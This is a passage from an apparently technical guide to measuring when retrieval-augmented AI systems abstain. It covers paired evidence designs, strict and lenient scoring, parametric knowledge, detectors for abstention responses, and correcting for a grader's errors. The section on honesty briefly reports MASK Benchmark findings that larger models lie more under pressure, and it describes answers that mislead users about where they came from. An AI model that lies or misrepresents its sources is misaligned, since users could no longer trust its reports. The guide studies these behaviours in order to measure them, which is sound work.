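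Detecting a false passage requires a second source. Setiawan had each model answer again from memory and abstain if the two answers conflicted. This cut the answer rate under misleading contexts to 13.3%. But with supportive passages, the models then declined about half of the questions they had previously answered correctly, often because the answer from memory was wrong.

GRAB-RAG also has labeling problems. Setiawan checked 200 altered passages and found that 13% no longer made sense. One, for example, named a brewery as the Republic of Indonesia's opponent. Leaving out the broken passages didn't change the pattern. He also checked that the evidence was missing by searching for the answer's words. A check of this kind missed 15 of the 62 sufficient contexts above, but it probably did little harm here, since the models would have answered more often if many of the passages had contained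 the answer.

### The same question with and without its evidence

Most tests use different questions for the evidence-present and evidence-absent groups. A system may abstain more on one group because its questions are harder or cover unfamiliar subjects. A *paired design* avoids this by asking each question twice, once with the evidence and once without. If the system answers with the evidence and abstains without it, its response depended on the evidence. A system that answers both times is disregarding the missing evidence, and one that abstains both times may just be cautious.

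Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, build their pairs by removing all the documents that annotators marked as support and keeping the near-miss documents. The question and the correct answer stay the same. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model only on contexts with support, it answered 66.1% of the supported questions correctly but also answered every question without support. When they added the matching contexts without support to the training data, the model still answered 66.1% of the supported questions correctly and answered none of the unsupported ones.

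The near-miss documents had to come from the same question. When Li and colleagues trained the model to abstain on documents from other questions, it still answered 66.6% of the unsupported questions in the test. Learning to reject irrelevant text evidently didn't teach it to notice a missing fact. The perfect score on unsupported questions also calls for some caution, because removing documents can leave cues such as a shorter context.

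*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization* adds a third run for each question. The model answers with no evidence, with only the supporting evidence, and with whatever the retriever returns. The first run estimates how the model would answer without the passages, which helps to identify correct answers that don't come from them. Comparing the other two runs shows how much of the benefit of good evidence remains when the model uses the retriever's results.

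*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) creates pairs by changing names instead of removing evidence. A program replaces each person, organization, place and date in the question and passages with an invented one of the same type, so that Los Angeles might become "Nova" wherever it appears. The model answers again, and the program translates any invented name in its answer back to the original. The two answers should agree if the passages determine the answer. If the model was instead relying on what it remembers about Los Angeles, it can't do the same for "Nova", and its answer will probably change. The method repeats this with three sets of names and abstains unless at least two of the new answers agree with the original.

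To test whether this method detects missing support, Nguyen and colleagues compared passages that supported the answer with passages that only mentioned the right names, using 500 cases of each. The table shows how often GPT-5.1's answers agreed after different kinds of change.

| Change to the names | Passages that support the answer | Passages that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names of the same type | 80.4% | 21.5% |
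| Real names of the same type | 68.7% | 47.5% |
| The same names, reworded | 81.1% | 80.0% |

Invented names separated the two groups best. Rewording barely separated them, because the model could still recognize the names and repeat what it remembered. A test that only checks whether a model gives the same answer twice would therefore miss many unsupported answers.

The method also worked for deciding when to abstain. It raised GPT-5.1's abstention rate on a set of unanswerable questions from 5.1% to 70.1%, while the model still abstained on only 0.3% of HotpotQA questions.

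Renaming tests how a model uses a passage, which isn't quite the same as testing whether the passage contains the answer. A model that misreads a passage in the same way every time would pass the test. Nguyen and colleagues asked people whether the evidence was sufficient in 200 cases. The method agreed with their judgments 83.5% of the time, so it can't replace human labels.

One of their examples shows how fine the judgment can be. A passage says that Gareth Bale spent much of his career as a winger, and the question is what position he played in his final season. The label "unanswerable" is strictly right. But an automatic sufficiency rater scored the passage 0.51, just enough to count as sufficient, and many people would also answer "winger".

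An evaluator who sets a strict cap on false answers therefore needs people to read a sample of the evidence-absent questions with their passages. As with false answers, showing that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong requires checking 299 randomly chosen questions and finding no wrong labels.

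## Whether a correct answer without evidence counts as a failure

The 1937 treaty in the SQuAD 2.0 paragraph was the International Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling. A model that gives this name from memory lowers its honesty rate as much as if it had given the decoy answer, "Bald Eagle Protection Act". Evaluators disagree about whether a correct answer from memory should count as a failure.

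### Strict and lenient rulings

Under a strict scoring rule, any answer to a question without evidence is a failure, because the test measures whether a system answers only from the evidence it is given. Zhao and colleagues mark a response wrong if it doesn't signal that the evidence is insufficient, even if the model gets the answer right from memory. Setiawan also marks a model wrong if it ignores a passage supporting a false answer and gives the true answer, because he wants to know whether models detect unreliable context.

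Under a lenient rule, only a wrong answer counts as a failure. In *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, Andrew (2026) calls the share of wrong answers the "unsafe-answer rate" and reports it alongside the share of questions the model answered.

Suppose two more invented systems each get 100 evidence-absent questions. System C answers 30 of them and gets 18 right. System D answers 14 and gets them all wrong.

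| | Failures, strict ruling | Failures, lenient ruling |
|---|---|---|
| System C | 30% | 12% |
| System D | 14% | 14% |

System C fails a 15% cap under the strict ruling and passes it under the lenient one. The systems also rank in opposite orders under the two rulings.

The best argument for strictness is that a lenient rate depends on how much the model learned about the test's subject in training. System C got 60% of its answers right, which is plausible for questions about Wikipedia articles. On a company's private files, it might answer just as often but get only 20% right. Its lenient failure rate would double to 24%, while its strict rate would stay at 30%. Answers learned in training can also go out of date. If a shop changes its refund policy, an answer that was right on the day of the test becomes wrong, even though the system hasn't changed.

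The argument for leniency is that users mostly want correct answers. System C gave 18 correct answers and 12 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does less than one and a half times as much harm as a correct answer does good, users are better off with those 30 answers than with 30 abstentions. The strict rate doesn't reflect this, because it would be 30% whether all of System C's answers were correct or none were.

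### Both rates on the same clinical notes

Andrew tested models on computer-generated hospital notes. For each note, a model had to say whether a diagnosis came before, after or at the same time as the start of treatment, or abstain. To remove the evidence, Andrew masked a word such as "before". If the note contained none of nine listed phrases, Andrew masked nothing and instead added a sentence saying that the cue had been omitted.

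Mistral Small 3.2, a model with 24 billion parameters, answered 331 of the 1,000 altered notes and got 48.3% of those right. Its failure rate is 33.1% under the strict ruling, which counts every answer as a failure, and 17.1% under the lenient one, which counts only wrong answers. All 331 answers were to the 421 notes with a masked word, where the two rates are 78.6% and 40.6%. The model abstained on every note with the added sentence stating that something was missing.

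Some of the correct answers were probably luck. There were only three possible answers, and the most common was right for 35.4% of the notes. A program that always gave that answer would have a lenient failure rate of about 65% without reading the notes, and on yes/no questions random guessing would lower the rate to 50%. Andrew acknowledges that lucky guesses can make the unsafe-answer rate too low. The rate can also be too high, because masking one word may leave other clues in the note, and an answer based on those clues isn't unsupported.

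In a further experiment, Andrew had a language model rewrite notes to remove the evidence without indicating that anything was missing. BioClinicalBERT, a small model for clinical text that Andrew had trained to abstain when a note announced an omission, gave an answer for all 81 rewritten notes. It got 59.3% right, compared with 93.8% on the original versions. The failure rate is 40.7% on the lenient measure, which counts only wrong answers, and 100% on the strict measure, which counts every answer given without evidence. The strict rate is more informative here because the model never responded to the missing evidence, whereas the lenient rate might suggest that it coped with most of the notes.

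The rewriting may not have removed every clue, though. On the 37 notes where the checks found no remaining clue, the model still answered correctly 56.8% of the time, compared with 35.4% for always giving the most common answer.

### Correct answers with insufficient context

Models can often answer correctly without sufficient context. Joren and colleagues tested leading 2024 models on three sets of questions and used their automatic rater to classify each question's context as sufficient or insufficient. When the context was insufficient, the models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. Under the strict ruling, all of those answers would be failures.

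Joren and colleagues looked through such cases and give eight reasons why a model might be right.

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| A yes/no question gives a 50% chance | Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year? |
| There are only a few possible answers | Which of two bands has more members? |
| The context has fragments, and the model infers the connection | A question about a video game's main character, where the model must infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series |
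| The context has some of the facts, and the model remembers the rest | The context lists a film's actresses but not the television role that the question asks about |
| The answer takes a long chain of reasoning | How many cyclists have won all three of the major women's tours in one year? |
| The question is ambiguous, and the model guesses the intended meaning | Who is the spouse of a cast member of a certain film? |
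| The rater or the grader made a mistake | – |
| The model already knew the answer | – |

They believe that the models' existing knowledge explains most of the correct answers. But the models still gave correct answers after Joren and colleagues excluded the questions that a model could answer with no context. An incomplete passage can evidently help a model reach an answer it wouldn't have produced alone, as in the example of the actress.

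That example is hard to judge under the strict ruling because the passage supplies half of the answer and memory supplies the other half, so the answer is neither grounded nor made up. Banning all outside knowledge wouldn't work either. Even in Joren and colleagues' own example of sufficient context, where Ali takes a train from Paris to Marseille, a reader must know where Marseille is to infer that he is in France. A strict evaluator therefore has to decide which background knowledge a system may use, and human labelers need the same rule.

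Supplying retrieved passages also made the models abstain less. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% of questions to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that any contextual information may make a model more confident. But part of the drop was appropriate, because many of the passages contained the answer.

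Thakur and colleagues found the reverse on questions that neither the passages nor the model's training could answer. Retrieval raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%, with a significant increase in 38 of the 40 configurations they tested. The studies used different models and prompts, so they don't contradict each other. But a fall in total abstentions doesn't establish that models have become worse at detecting missing evidence.

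A system could run Joren and colleagues' rater on every question and abstain whenever the context was insufficient, but they call this "heavy-handed" because it would discard the answers that are correct despite insufficient context. They instead propose a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer is wrong from two signals, the rater's label and the model's own estimate that its answer is right. The system abstains when the predicted risk of error exceeds a set limit, which could be lower for a hospital than for a creative writing tool.

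For most models and datasets, using a regression to combine the rater's verdict with the model's confidence gave more accurate answers than confidence alone, at the same share of questions answered. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B when it answered only its safest questions, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of them. Gemma showed no gain on MuSiQue because the regression gave the rater's verdict no weight.

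These gains don't settle the dispute, because they are gains in the share of given answers that were correct. Correct answers from memory raise that share, so a method that keeps them will look better than one that discards them. The blanket rule may still be right for a buyer who wants every answer to have a source.

### How memory inflates the competence rate

Parametric knowledge also affects the questions that do have evidence. If a model can answer a question from its parameters alone, it can score a point for competence without using the passage, and the competence rate doesn't distinguish such answers from those based on the passage.

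Suppose System A could correctly answer 240 of the 800 evidence-present questions without any passages, and System B could correctly answer 80. Suppose also that each system still gets those questions right when it has the passages.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Competence rate | 640/800 = 80% | 580/800 = 72.5% |
| Competence rate without the questions it already knew | 400/560 = 71.4% | 500/720 = 69.4% |

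System A's lead shrinks from 7.5 points to 2. The second row is probably the better guide to performance on a company's private documents, where neither system could rely on memory. It still doesn't measure reading alone, because a model may well read the passage even when it can answer from memory, and the questions it can answer that way are likely to be easier than the rest.

The DeclineCraft results show how much it can matter whether answers from memory count. On the answerable questions, the models averaged 24.3% accuracy without retrieval and 68.5% with it. Gemini 3 Flash scored 76.2% with retrieval, and the much smaller Qwen3 4B, in its thinking mode, scored 64.3%. From memory alone they scored 54.1% and 12.0%, so the retrieved passages added 22 points for Gemini and 52 for Qwen. DeclineCraft permits the use of memory, so the scores with retrieval are correct by its rules, but someone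 choosing a model for unfamiliar documents would still want to see the scores without retrieval too.

### Controls for parametric knowledge

The simplest control is to ask the same questions without any context. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a comparison of commercial RAG products, includes both OpenAI's retrieval system running on gpt-5.4 and the same model without retrieval. The difference between their results estimates how much retrieval adds.

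Thakur and colleagues also ran the models without retrieval to check that their 300 unanswerable questions could not be answered from memory. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%. Its training data ends in June 2024, before any of the relevant wiki pages existed, so its correct answers must have been guesses based on older rules of the game. No model with an unknown training cutoff scored higher, so Thakur and colleagues found no sign that those models had seen the pages.

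This check could miss some leaks. Abstentions score zero, so a cautious model could have seen some of the pages and still have scored below 19.8%. Thakur and colleagues also kept questions that a model could get right by assuming an old rule applies to a new item. For example, a model could assume that copper tools accept an enchantment because iron tools do. They count such an answer as a failure even if it is right, because neither the documents nor the training data establishes it.

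A run without context also misses the cases where an incomplete passage helps a model recall the answer, as Joren and colleagues' results showed. A safer control is to write questions that a model can't answer from memory. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) uses invented companies, products and people. One question is about the research theme that a fictional firm, GreenWave, took up in 2024. To answer it, a model has to connect a document about the firm's university partner with a table of research grants. People checked that no question could be answered from a model's training alone and that the inventions didn't contradict real facts.

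The benchmark has 54 questions with evidence and makes 54 more by removing the supporting documents. Its subjects are invented, so a model can be right without evidence only by luck, and the failure rate should be nearly the same whether or not such answers count as failures. The test is small, so even a perfect record on the 54 evidence-absent questions shows only that the false-answer rate is below about 5.4%. Models may also abstain more readily on unfamiliar companies than on famous ones, in which case the result would overstate how well they abstain in general.

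The remaining option is to alter a real document so that it supports a different answer. A model that gives the altered answer was probably using the passage, and one that gives the original answer was using memory. Setiawan's misleading passages can serve as such a test. He compared five ways of deciding when to abstain, and across all five, only 4.3% of the models' 2,350 answers were correct, so memory seldom overrode the passage. These small models got only 12.0% of the questions right without passages, so a larger model might answer from memory more often.

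An evaluator who alters documents needs to decide beforehand whether to test reading or the detection of false passages, because a model that repeats the false answer from an altered document passes the first test and fails the second.

### Whether abstaining is honesty

System C may have believed all 30 of its answers, including the 12 wrong ones, so whether its low honesty rate reflects dishonesty depends on how honesty is defined.

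*The MASK Benchmark* distinguishes lies from honest mistakes. It first gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write a misleading press statement. It then asks about the same fact neutrally three times and treats a consistent reply as the model's belief. A statement that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, while a false statement that matches it counts as inaccurate. Evasive replies do not count as lies.

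Across 27 models from 2025 and earlier, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (correlation 0.87) but tended to lie more under pressure (correlation with honesty −0.60). A test that only marked answers right or wrong would have missed the increase in lying.

The table applies both rulings and this definition of lying to possible responses about the 1937 treaty.

| Response | Strict ruling | Lenient ruling | Is it a lie? |
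|---|---|---|---|
| The passage doesn't give the name | Pass | Pass | No |
| The right name, with no source | Fail | Pass | No |
| A wrong name that the model believes | Fail | Fail | No |
| The right name, with a claim that the passage gives it | Fail | Pass | Yes, if the model believes that the passage doesn't |

An answer that gives the right name with no source is hard to score. The model asserts nothing it disbelieves, but the user knows the system is supposed to answer from the documents and will reasonably assume the name came from them. The answer can therefore mislead the user about its source without containing a false statement. *The MASK Benchmark* deliberately covers only explicit falsehoods and leaves out deception by withholding information, so a good score on it wouldn't rule out this problem.

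An evaluator could test for it with the same method, by neutrally asking the model after it answers whether the passage contains the name. If the model consistently says no, it gave an unsupported answer even though it could recognize that the support was missing. If it says yes, it misread the passage. Both count as the same failure in the honesty rate.

Abstentions can be misleading too. If a passage omits a name that the model knows, the model can truthfully say "The passage doesn't give the name" but not "I don't know." Most tests count both as abstentions, so a model could have a perfect honesty rate while repeatedly misdescribing what it knows. The honesty rate measures obedience to an instruction to stay within the evidence, which is worth measuring, though calling it "honesty" overstates what it shows.

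### Answers labeled as coming from memory

A system can give a remembered answer and disclose that it comes from memory, instead of abstaining or presenting the answer as grounded. For example, it can respond that the passage doesn't name the treaty, then add that, from memory, it was the International Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling. The user gets the answer and knows to check it.

In the response format Zhao and colleagues designed, the model starts by either quoting its evidence or stating that the evidence is insufficient and that it is relying on its own knowledge. In the second case, it may still give its best answer, with a warning that the answer could be wrong. Training gives no reward for this remembered answer, so it doesn't encourage the model to memorize more facts.

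Under their scoring rule, a labeled answer passes even if it is wrong. Suppose that System C had labeled 20 of its 30 answers.

| System C's answers | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as coming from memory | 12 | 8 |
| Not labeled | 6 | 4 |

If every answer counts as a failure, the failure rate is 30%. If only unlabeled answers count, as Zhao and colleagues propose, it is 10%. If only wrong answers count, it is 12%, and if an answer has to be both wrong and unlabeled, it is 4%. All four figures describe the same responses, so the full table is more useful than any single rate.

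If a rule accepts warning labels, a system that labeled every answer would never fail on evidence-absent questions, and users would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Evaluators who accept labels therefore also need to report how often a system labels an answer that the passage does support. This needless-label rate serves the same purpose as the over-abstention rate.

Whether a label is enough depends on who or what reads the answer. A shopper can treat a remembered answer as a hint, while a hospital may not want its assistant to offer a remembered drug dose at all. Zhao and colleagues' model puts its final answer in a separate field, so a program that reads only that field would pass on the dose without the label.

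## Deciding what counts as an abstention

Once the labels are right, a grader still has to sort the responses into answers and abstentions. A grader that is too quick to classify responses as abstentions lowers the competence rate by misclassifying correct answers and raises the honesty rate by misclassifying unsupported ones.

### Borderline responses

Suppose a passage describes a whaling treaty without giving its date, and a user asks what year it was signed. The table shows some possible responses and a reasonable way to count each.

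| Response | Count it as |
|---|---|
| "The passage doesn't give the year." | Abstention |
| "The year is not stated, but it was probably 1937." | Answer |
| "It was some time in the 1930s." | Answer |
| "There was no such treaty." | Answer |
| "Which treaty do you mean?" | Other: clarifying question |
| "I can't discuss the killing of animals." | Other: safety refusal |
| A blank, or text that breaks off | Other: failure |

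Evaluators disagree most about the hedged answer in the second row. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets, counts a response as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty or adds caveats. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which covers questions about what a robot has seen, instead counts any response that gives a candidate answer as an answer, even "Most likely red".

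Suppose System A hedged 64 of its 640 correct answers and 40 of its 80 unsupported ones. Under the narrow rule, which counts hedged answers as answers, its competence rate stays at 80% and its honesty rate at 60%. Under the broad rule, which counts them as abstentions, its competence rate falls to 72% and its honesty rate rises to 80%. The narrow rule suits grounded question answering better, because a user who reads "probably 1937" still gets a date that the passage doesn't support. An evaluator who accepts answers labeled as coming from memory can report them in a separate column.

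A two-part question may call for a partial answer, which fits none of the five outcomes. If the passage names the countries that signed the treaty but not the year, for example, the best response gives the countries and declines to give the year. It's easiest to split such questions before the test. Liu and colleagues faced a similar case in office tasks and counted an agent as abstaining if it finished the safe steps but stopped at the flawed one. They added this rule to their judge's instructions because the judge had missed such cases.

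A reply such as "There was no such treaty" makes a claim that the passage doesn't support, even though it sounds cautious. In DeclineCraft, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor isn't a recognized item and so gives no protection, although the game had added it after the collection's cut-off date. Thakur and colleagues count such denials as failures. When they counted them as abstentions instead, their findings about retrieval held, but their findings about release dates and letting models think before answering changed.

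Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) asked a model called Jev 100 questions about an organ that doesn't exist. Jev chose "I don't know" 10 times and "None of the above" 38 times, so its honesty rate is 10% or 48%, depending on whether "None of the above" counts as an abstention.

Safety refusals need a separate count because they don't depend on the passage. If a hospital's assistant refused every question about doses, it would be scored as correct on all the dose questions that lack evidence, without reading the guidelines. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly left a set of safety questions out of their benchmark because they wanted to test how models handle uncertainty.

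Clarifying questions should also be counted separately, at least when the test question is clear and only the evidence is missing. A system that asks which treaty the user means hasn't told them that the passage lacks the date. If a system often asks for clarification, the evaluator should check whether the test questions are ambiguous.

### Failures are not abstentions

Suppose a software fault makes System B return a blank for one question in ten in both groups, while the rest of its responses keep the same proportions. It gives 522 correct answers and 162 abstentions on the evidence-present questions, and 18 answers and 162 abstentions on the evidence-absent ones. Across both groups, 100 responses are blank.

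| Treatment of the 100 blanks | Competence rate | Over-abstention rate | Honesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as abstentions | 65.25% | 30.25% | 91% |
| Left out of the test | 72.5% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Counted separately, with no credit | 65.25% | 20.25% | 81% |

Counting blank outputs as abstentions makes the faulty system seem better at abstaining than the working one. It also makes the drop in correct answers look like caution, so a developer might lower the answering threshold instead of fixing the software. Excluding blanks from the counts hides the fault completely.

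The third treatment is the best default because it keeps the denominators fixed and a system can't raise either rate by crashing. The shortfall in honesty then includes 20 blanks as well as 18 false answers, so the evaluator needs to report both counts.

Published tests differ in how they score refusals and failed responses. Sinha and McDonald counted failed calls as abstentions, which made no practical difference because there were only 3 in 31,928 responses. Thakur and colleagues excluded responses that hit the length limit from their abstention rate but gave them zero for accuracy. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, marks refusals, unreadable responses and software errors as incorrect. That suits an exam where every question has an answer, but in a grounded test it would penalize justified abstentions.

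The parser, the program that extracts the answer from each response, determines which responses count as unreadable. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) tracks incomplete and invalid responses separately from abstentions, and warns that changing the parser changes which responses enter the calculation. Two parsers applied to the same responses can therefore produce abstention rates with different denominators.

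### Phrases, fields and judges

The simplest detector looks for set phrases. In 2023, Chen and colleagues told models to decline with one exact sentence. When they counted only that sentence, ChatGPT declined 24.67% of the English questions and 5.33% of the Chinese ones. When they used ChatGPT to judge the same responses, its rates rose to 45.00% and 43.33%. The ranking of models also changed. Qwen-7B-Chat had the highest English rate by exact match but the third highest when ChatGPT judged the responses.

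A longer list of phrases catches more abstentions but also flags some answers. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, told models to avoid harmless topics such as rivers, then checked several detectors on 934 responses that people had labeled. Their phrase list wrongly flagged 13.1% of the answers, many of which began by abstaining and then helped anyway. They reduced the errors to 8.8% by adding a rule that counted a response as an answer if a word like "however" introduced more than 100 words of text. That rule wouldn't recognize "not stated, but probably 1937" as an answer, because the text after "but" is far too short.

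Phrase lists also need to suit the subject. Vasisht and colleagues used a list that includes "illegal", so it would count a correct answer that the treaty made it illegal to hunt right whales as an abstention. But *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports that a keyword detector made only four errors in an audit of 4,500 outputs on mathematics and code questions.

A structured field avoids most of this guesswork because the system labels each response as an answer or an abstention. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses the simplest form, a prompt that asks for the single word "UNANSWERABLE" when the passage lacks the answer. Sinha and McDonald had most of their models fill in a true-or-false field alongside the answer.

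The evaluator still has to decide what to do when fields conflict. Sinha and McDonald follow the true-or-false field, so a response marked answerable counts as an answer even if it contains no text from the report. In *JMed48k*, some GPT-5 models returned an empty list of answers and explained that the figure was missing, which is a refusal. A structured field is also a fair test only if the product uses one. If users see free text, they still get a guess when a model marks a question unanswerable but guesses in its explanation.

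For free text, most evaluators now use a language model as the judge, and several have compared their judges with human labels. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used 100 responses to check a detector that combines keywords with a judge. The table compares its error rates with others; the largest sample is the 934 responses above. The figures marked "about" are calculated from each study's published totals.

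| Detector | Answers taken for abstentions | Abstentions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list (Vasisht and colleagues) | 13.1% | 2.4% |
| Phrase list with length rule (Vasisht and colleagues) | 8.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o with examples (Vasisht and colleagues) | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o (Kirichenko and colleagues) | about 2% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Kirichenko and colleagues) | about 9% | 17% |
| GPT-4o (Wu and colleagues) | about 3% | 15% |
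| Keywords and judge (*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*) | 19.4% | 9.1% |
| Judge for office tasks (Liu and colleagues) | about 3% | 0% |

GPT-4o appears three times with quite different errors, so a judge's error rates depend heavily on its instructions and on the responses it reads. An evaluator therefore can't rely on error rates measured in another study.

Errors of this size can change whether a system passes. If the keyword-and-judge detector graded System B with the error rates in the table, it would misclassify about 113 of the 580 correct answers as abstentions, and the measured competence rate would fall from 72.5% to about 58%. It would also count about 16 justified abstentions as answers and about 4 false answers as abstentions, so the measured honesty rate would fall from 90% to about 84%. System B would then appear to miss minimums of 70% for competence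 and 85% for honesty, although it meets both.

Most of that detector's mistakes came from hedging. Some responses discussed missing information at length but ended with a definite answer. Others gave a valid negative answer, such as "No" or "Neither", which the judge misclassified as an abstention. A grader for legal questions should be tested on such negative answers, since "No" is often the correct answer when the question is whether a contract limits liability.

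Overall agreement can hide the direction of such errors. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), the judge agreed with a human annotator 84% of the time, and in 10 of the 16 disagreements only the judge labeled the response an abstention. Human annotators agreed with each other more often in the 100-response check above, where all three gave the same label to 93 responses. In *PhantomBench* (2026), however, the judge agreed with human annotators at least as often as they agreed with each other, on 120 responses.

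Judging only the final answer avoids mistaking doubts expressed during the reasoning for an abstention. *REIN* (2026), a method for training models to abstain, does this, and it treats a final answer that mixes an abstention with a substantive answer as invalid. For a grounded test, it's better to count the mixture as an answer, because the user still receives the unsupported claim.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

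If an evaluator knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true false-answer rate. Let *s* be the share of answers that the grader recognizes as answers, and *w* the share of abstentions that it wrongly flags as answers. If the true false-answer rate is *F*, the observed rate *p* will on average be:

*p* = *s* × *F* + *w* × (1 − *F*)

Solving for *F* gives:

*F* = (*p* − *w*) ÷ (*s* − *w*)

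Suppose a grader detects 95% of answers and wrongly flags 3% of abstentions as answers. An observed false-answer rate of 5% then corresponds to a true rate of (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.95 − 0.03), or about 2.2%. Among 200 questions, the grader would count 10 answers, but only about 4 would be real and the other 6 would be abstentions. Wrongly flagged abstentions matter more here than missed answers because an honest system abstains so often.

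*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The paper also gives an interval that allows for uncertainty about the grader. If the 95% and 3% came from 100 human-labeled answers and 100 human-labeled abstentions, the interval for the false-answer rate in the example would run from 0% to about 7.3%, which is too wide to show that a system meets a 5% cap.

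Labeling those 200 responses would take as much work as reading all 200 evidence-absent responses in the test, so on a test of this size it makes more sense for people to read them all. The correction becomes useful when there are thousands of responses to grade.

The correction also fails when the observed rate is below *w*, because the estimate becomes negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to count similar comments in peer reviews, sets such estimates to zero. With very few labels, the estimates can be useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labeled examples of one kind for one of its film datasets, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

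The correction is riskier when comparing systems, because a grader may judge answers in one system's style more accurately than answers in another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge by *s* − *w*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The grader in the example scores 0.92. When Mistral Large judged whether answers to biology questions were correct, its score was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Fiedler found that correcting both models with one shared set of error rates can reverse a comparison and produce an interval that makes the wrong result look certain. Each system therefore needs its own labeled sample.

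### Keeping the two groups comparable

The two rates describe one system only if both groups of questions are tested under the same conditions, most importantly with the same prompt. In *Jev in Medicine*, GPT-4o recognized 3.7% of the unanswerable questions with an ordinary prompt and 44.4% to 51.8% with prompts that warned about such questions. An evaluator who gave the warning only with evidence-absent questions would raise the honesty rate without lowering competence. A deployed system couldn't be prompted this way, because its operator can't know in advance which questions lack evidence.

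The questions should also come in shuffled order, each in a new conversation. Otherwise, a run of evidence-absent questions could lead the system to keep abstaining. If the model or its server changes during the test, shuffling also spreads the effect across both groups of questions.

A question's length and format should not reveal whether it is answerable, because a model can learn to use such cues, as the earlier example with the number of passages showed. Thakur and colleagues dropped questions that contained words like "new" or "recently", which would have revealed that the questions were about later additions to the game. *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether assistants remember charts and screens from earlier in a conversation, pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable one that has the same topic, local cues and response format.

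Whoever grades abstention shouldn't know which group a question belongs to either. Kirichenko and colleagues and *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* both tell the judge in its prompt whether the model should abstain, and Wu and colleagues' prompt includes the correct answer. A judge with that information might read "probably 1937" as an abstention when the evidence is absent and as an answer when it is present, which would inflate both rates. People who check the judge should label responses without seeing its verdicts. The labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, which may have biased the human labels toward it.

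Finally, the evaluator should choose the answering threshold, the prompt and the grader's instructions using data separate from the test set. Kirichenko and colleagues used half of their 300 labeled responses to improve the judge and the other half to measure its accuracy. *REIN* likewise finalizes its parser before the evaluation and gives the parser no access to the correct answers.

### A reporting table

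A report can give all of this in a few lines, as in the hypothetical example below for System B. The 95% intervals assume that the questions are independent. In this example, the system used a structured field, and people also read every evidence-absent response.

| Item | System B |
|---|---|
| Evidence present (800) | 580 correct, 40 wrong, 180 abstentions, 0 other |
| Evidence absent (200) | 180 abstentions, 20 answers, 0 other |
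| Competence rate | 72.5% (69.3% to 75.6%) |
| Honesty rate | 90.0% (85.0% to 93.8%) |
| Over-abstention rate | 180/800 = 22.5% |
| Extraction accuracy | 580/620 = 93.5% |
| Failures, safety refusals and clarifying questions | 0 of 1,000; would earn no credit on either rate |
| Hedged answers | Count as answers |
| Correct answers without evidence | Count as false answers |
| Grading | Structured field; people read all 200 evidence-absent responses without seeing the labels |
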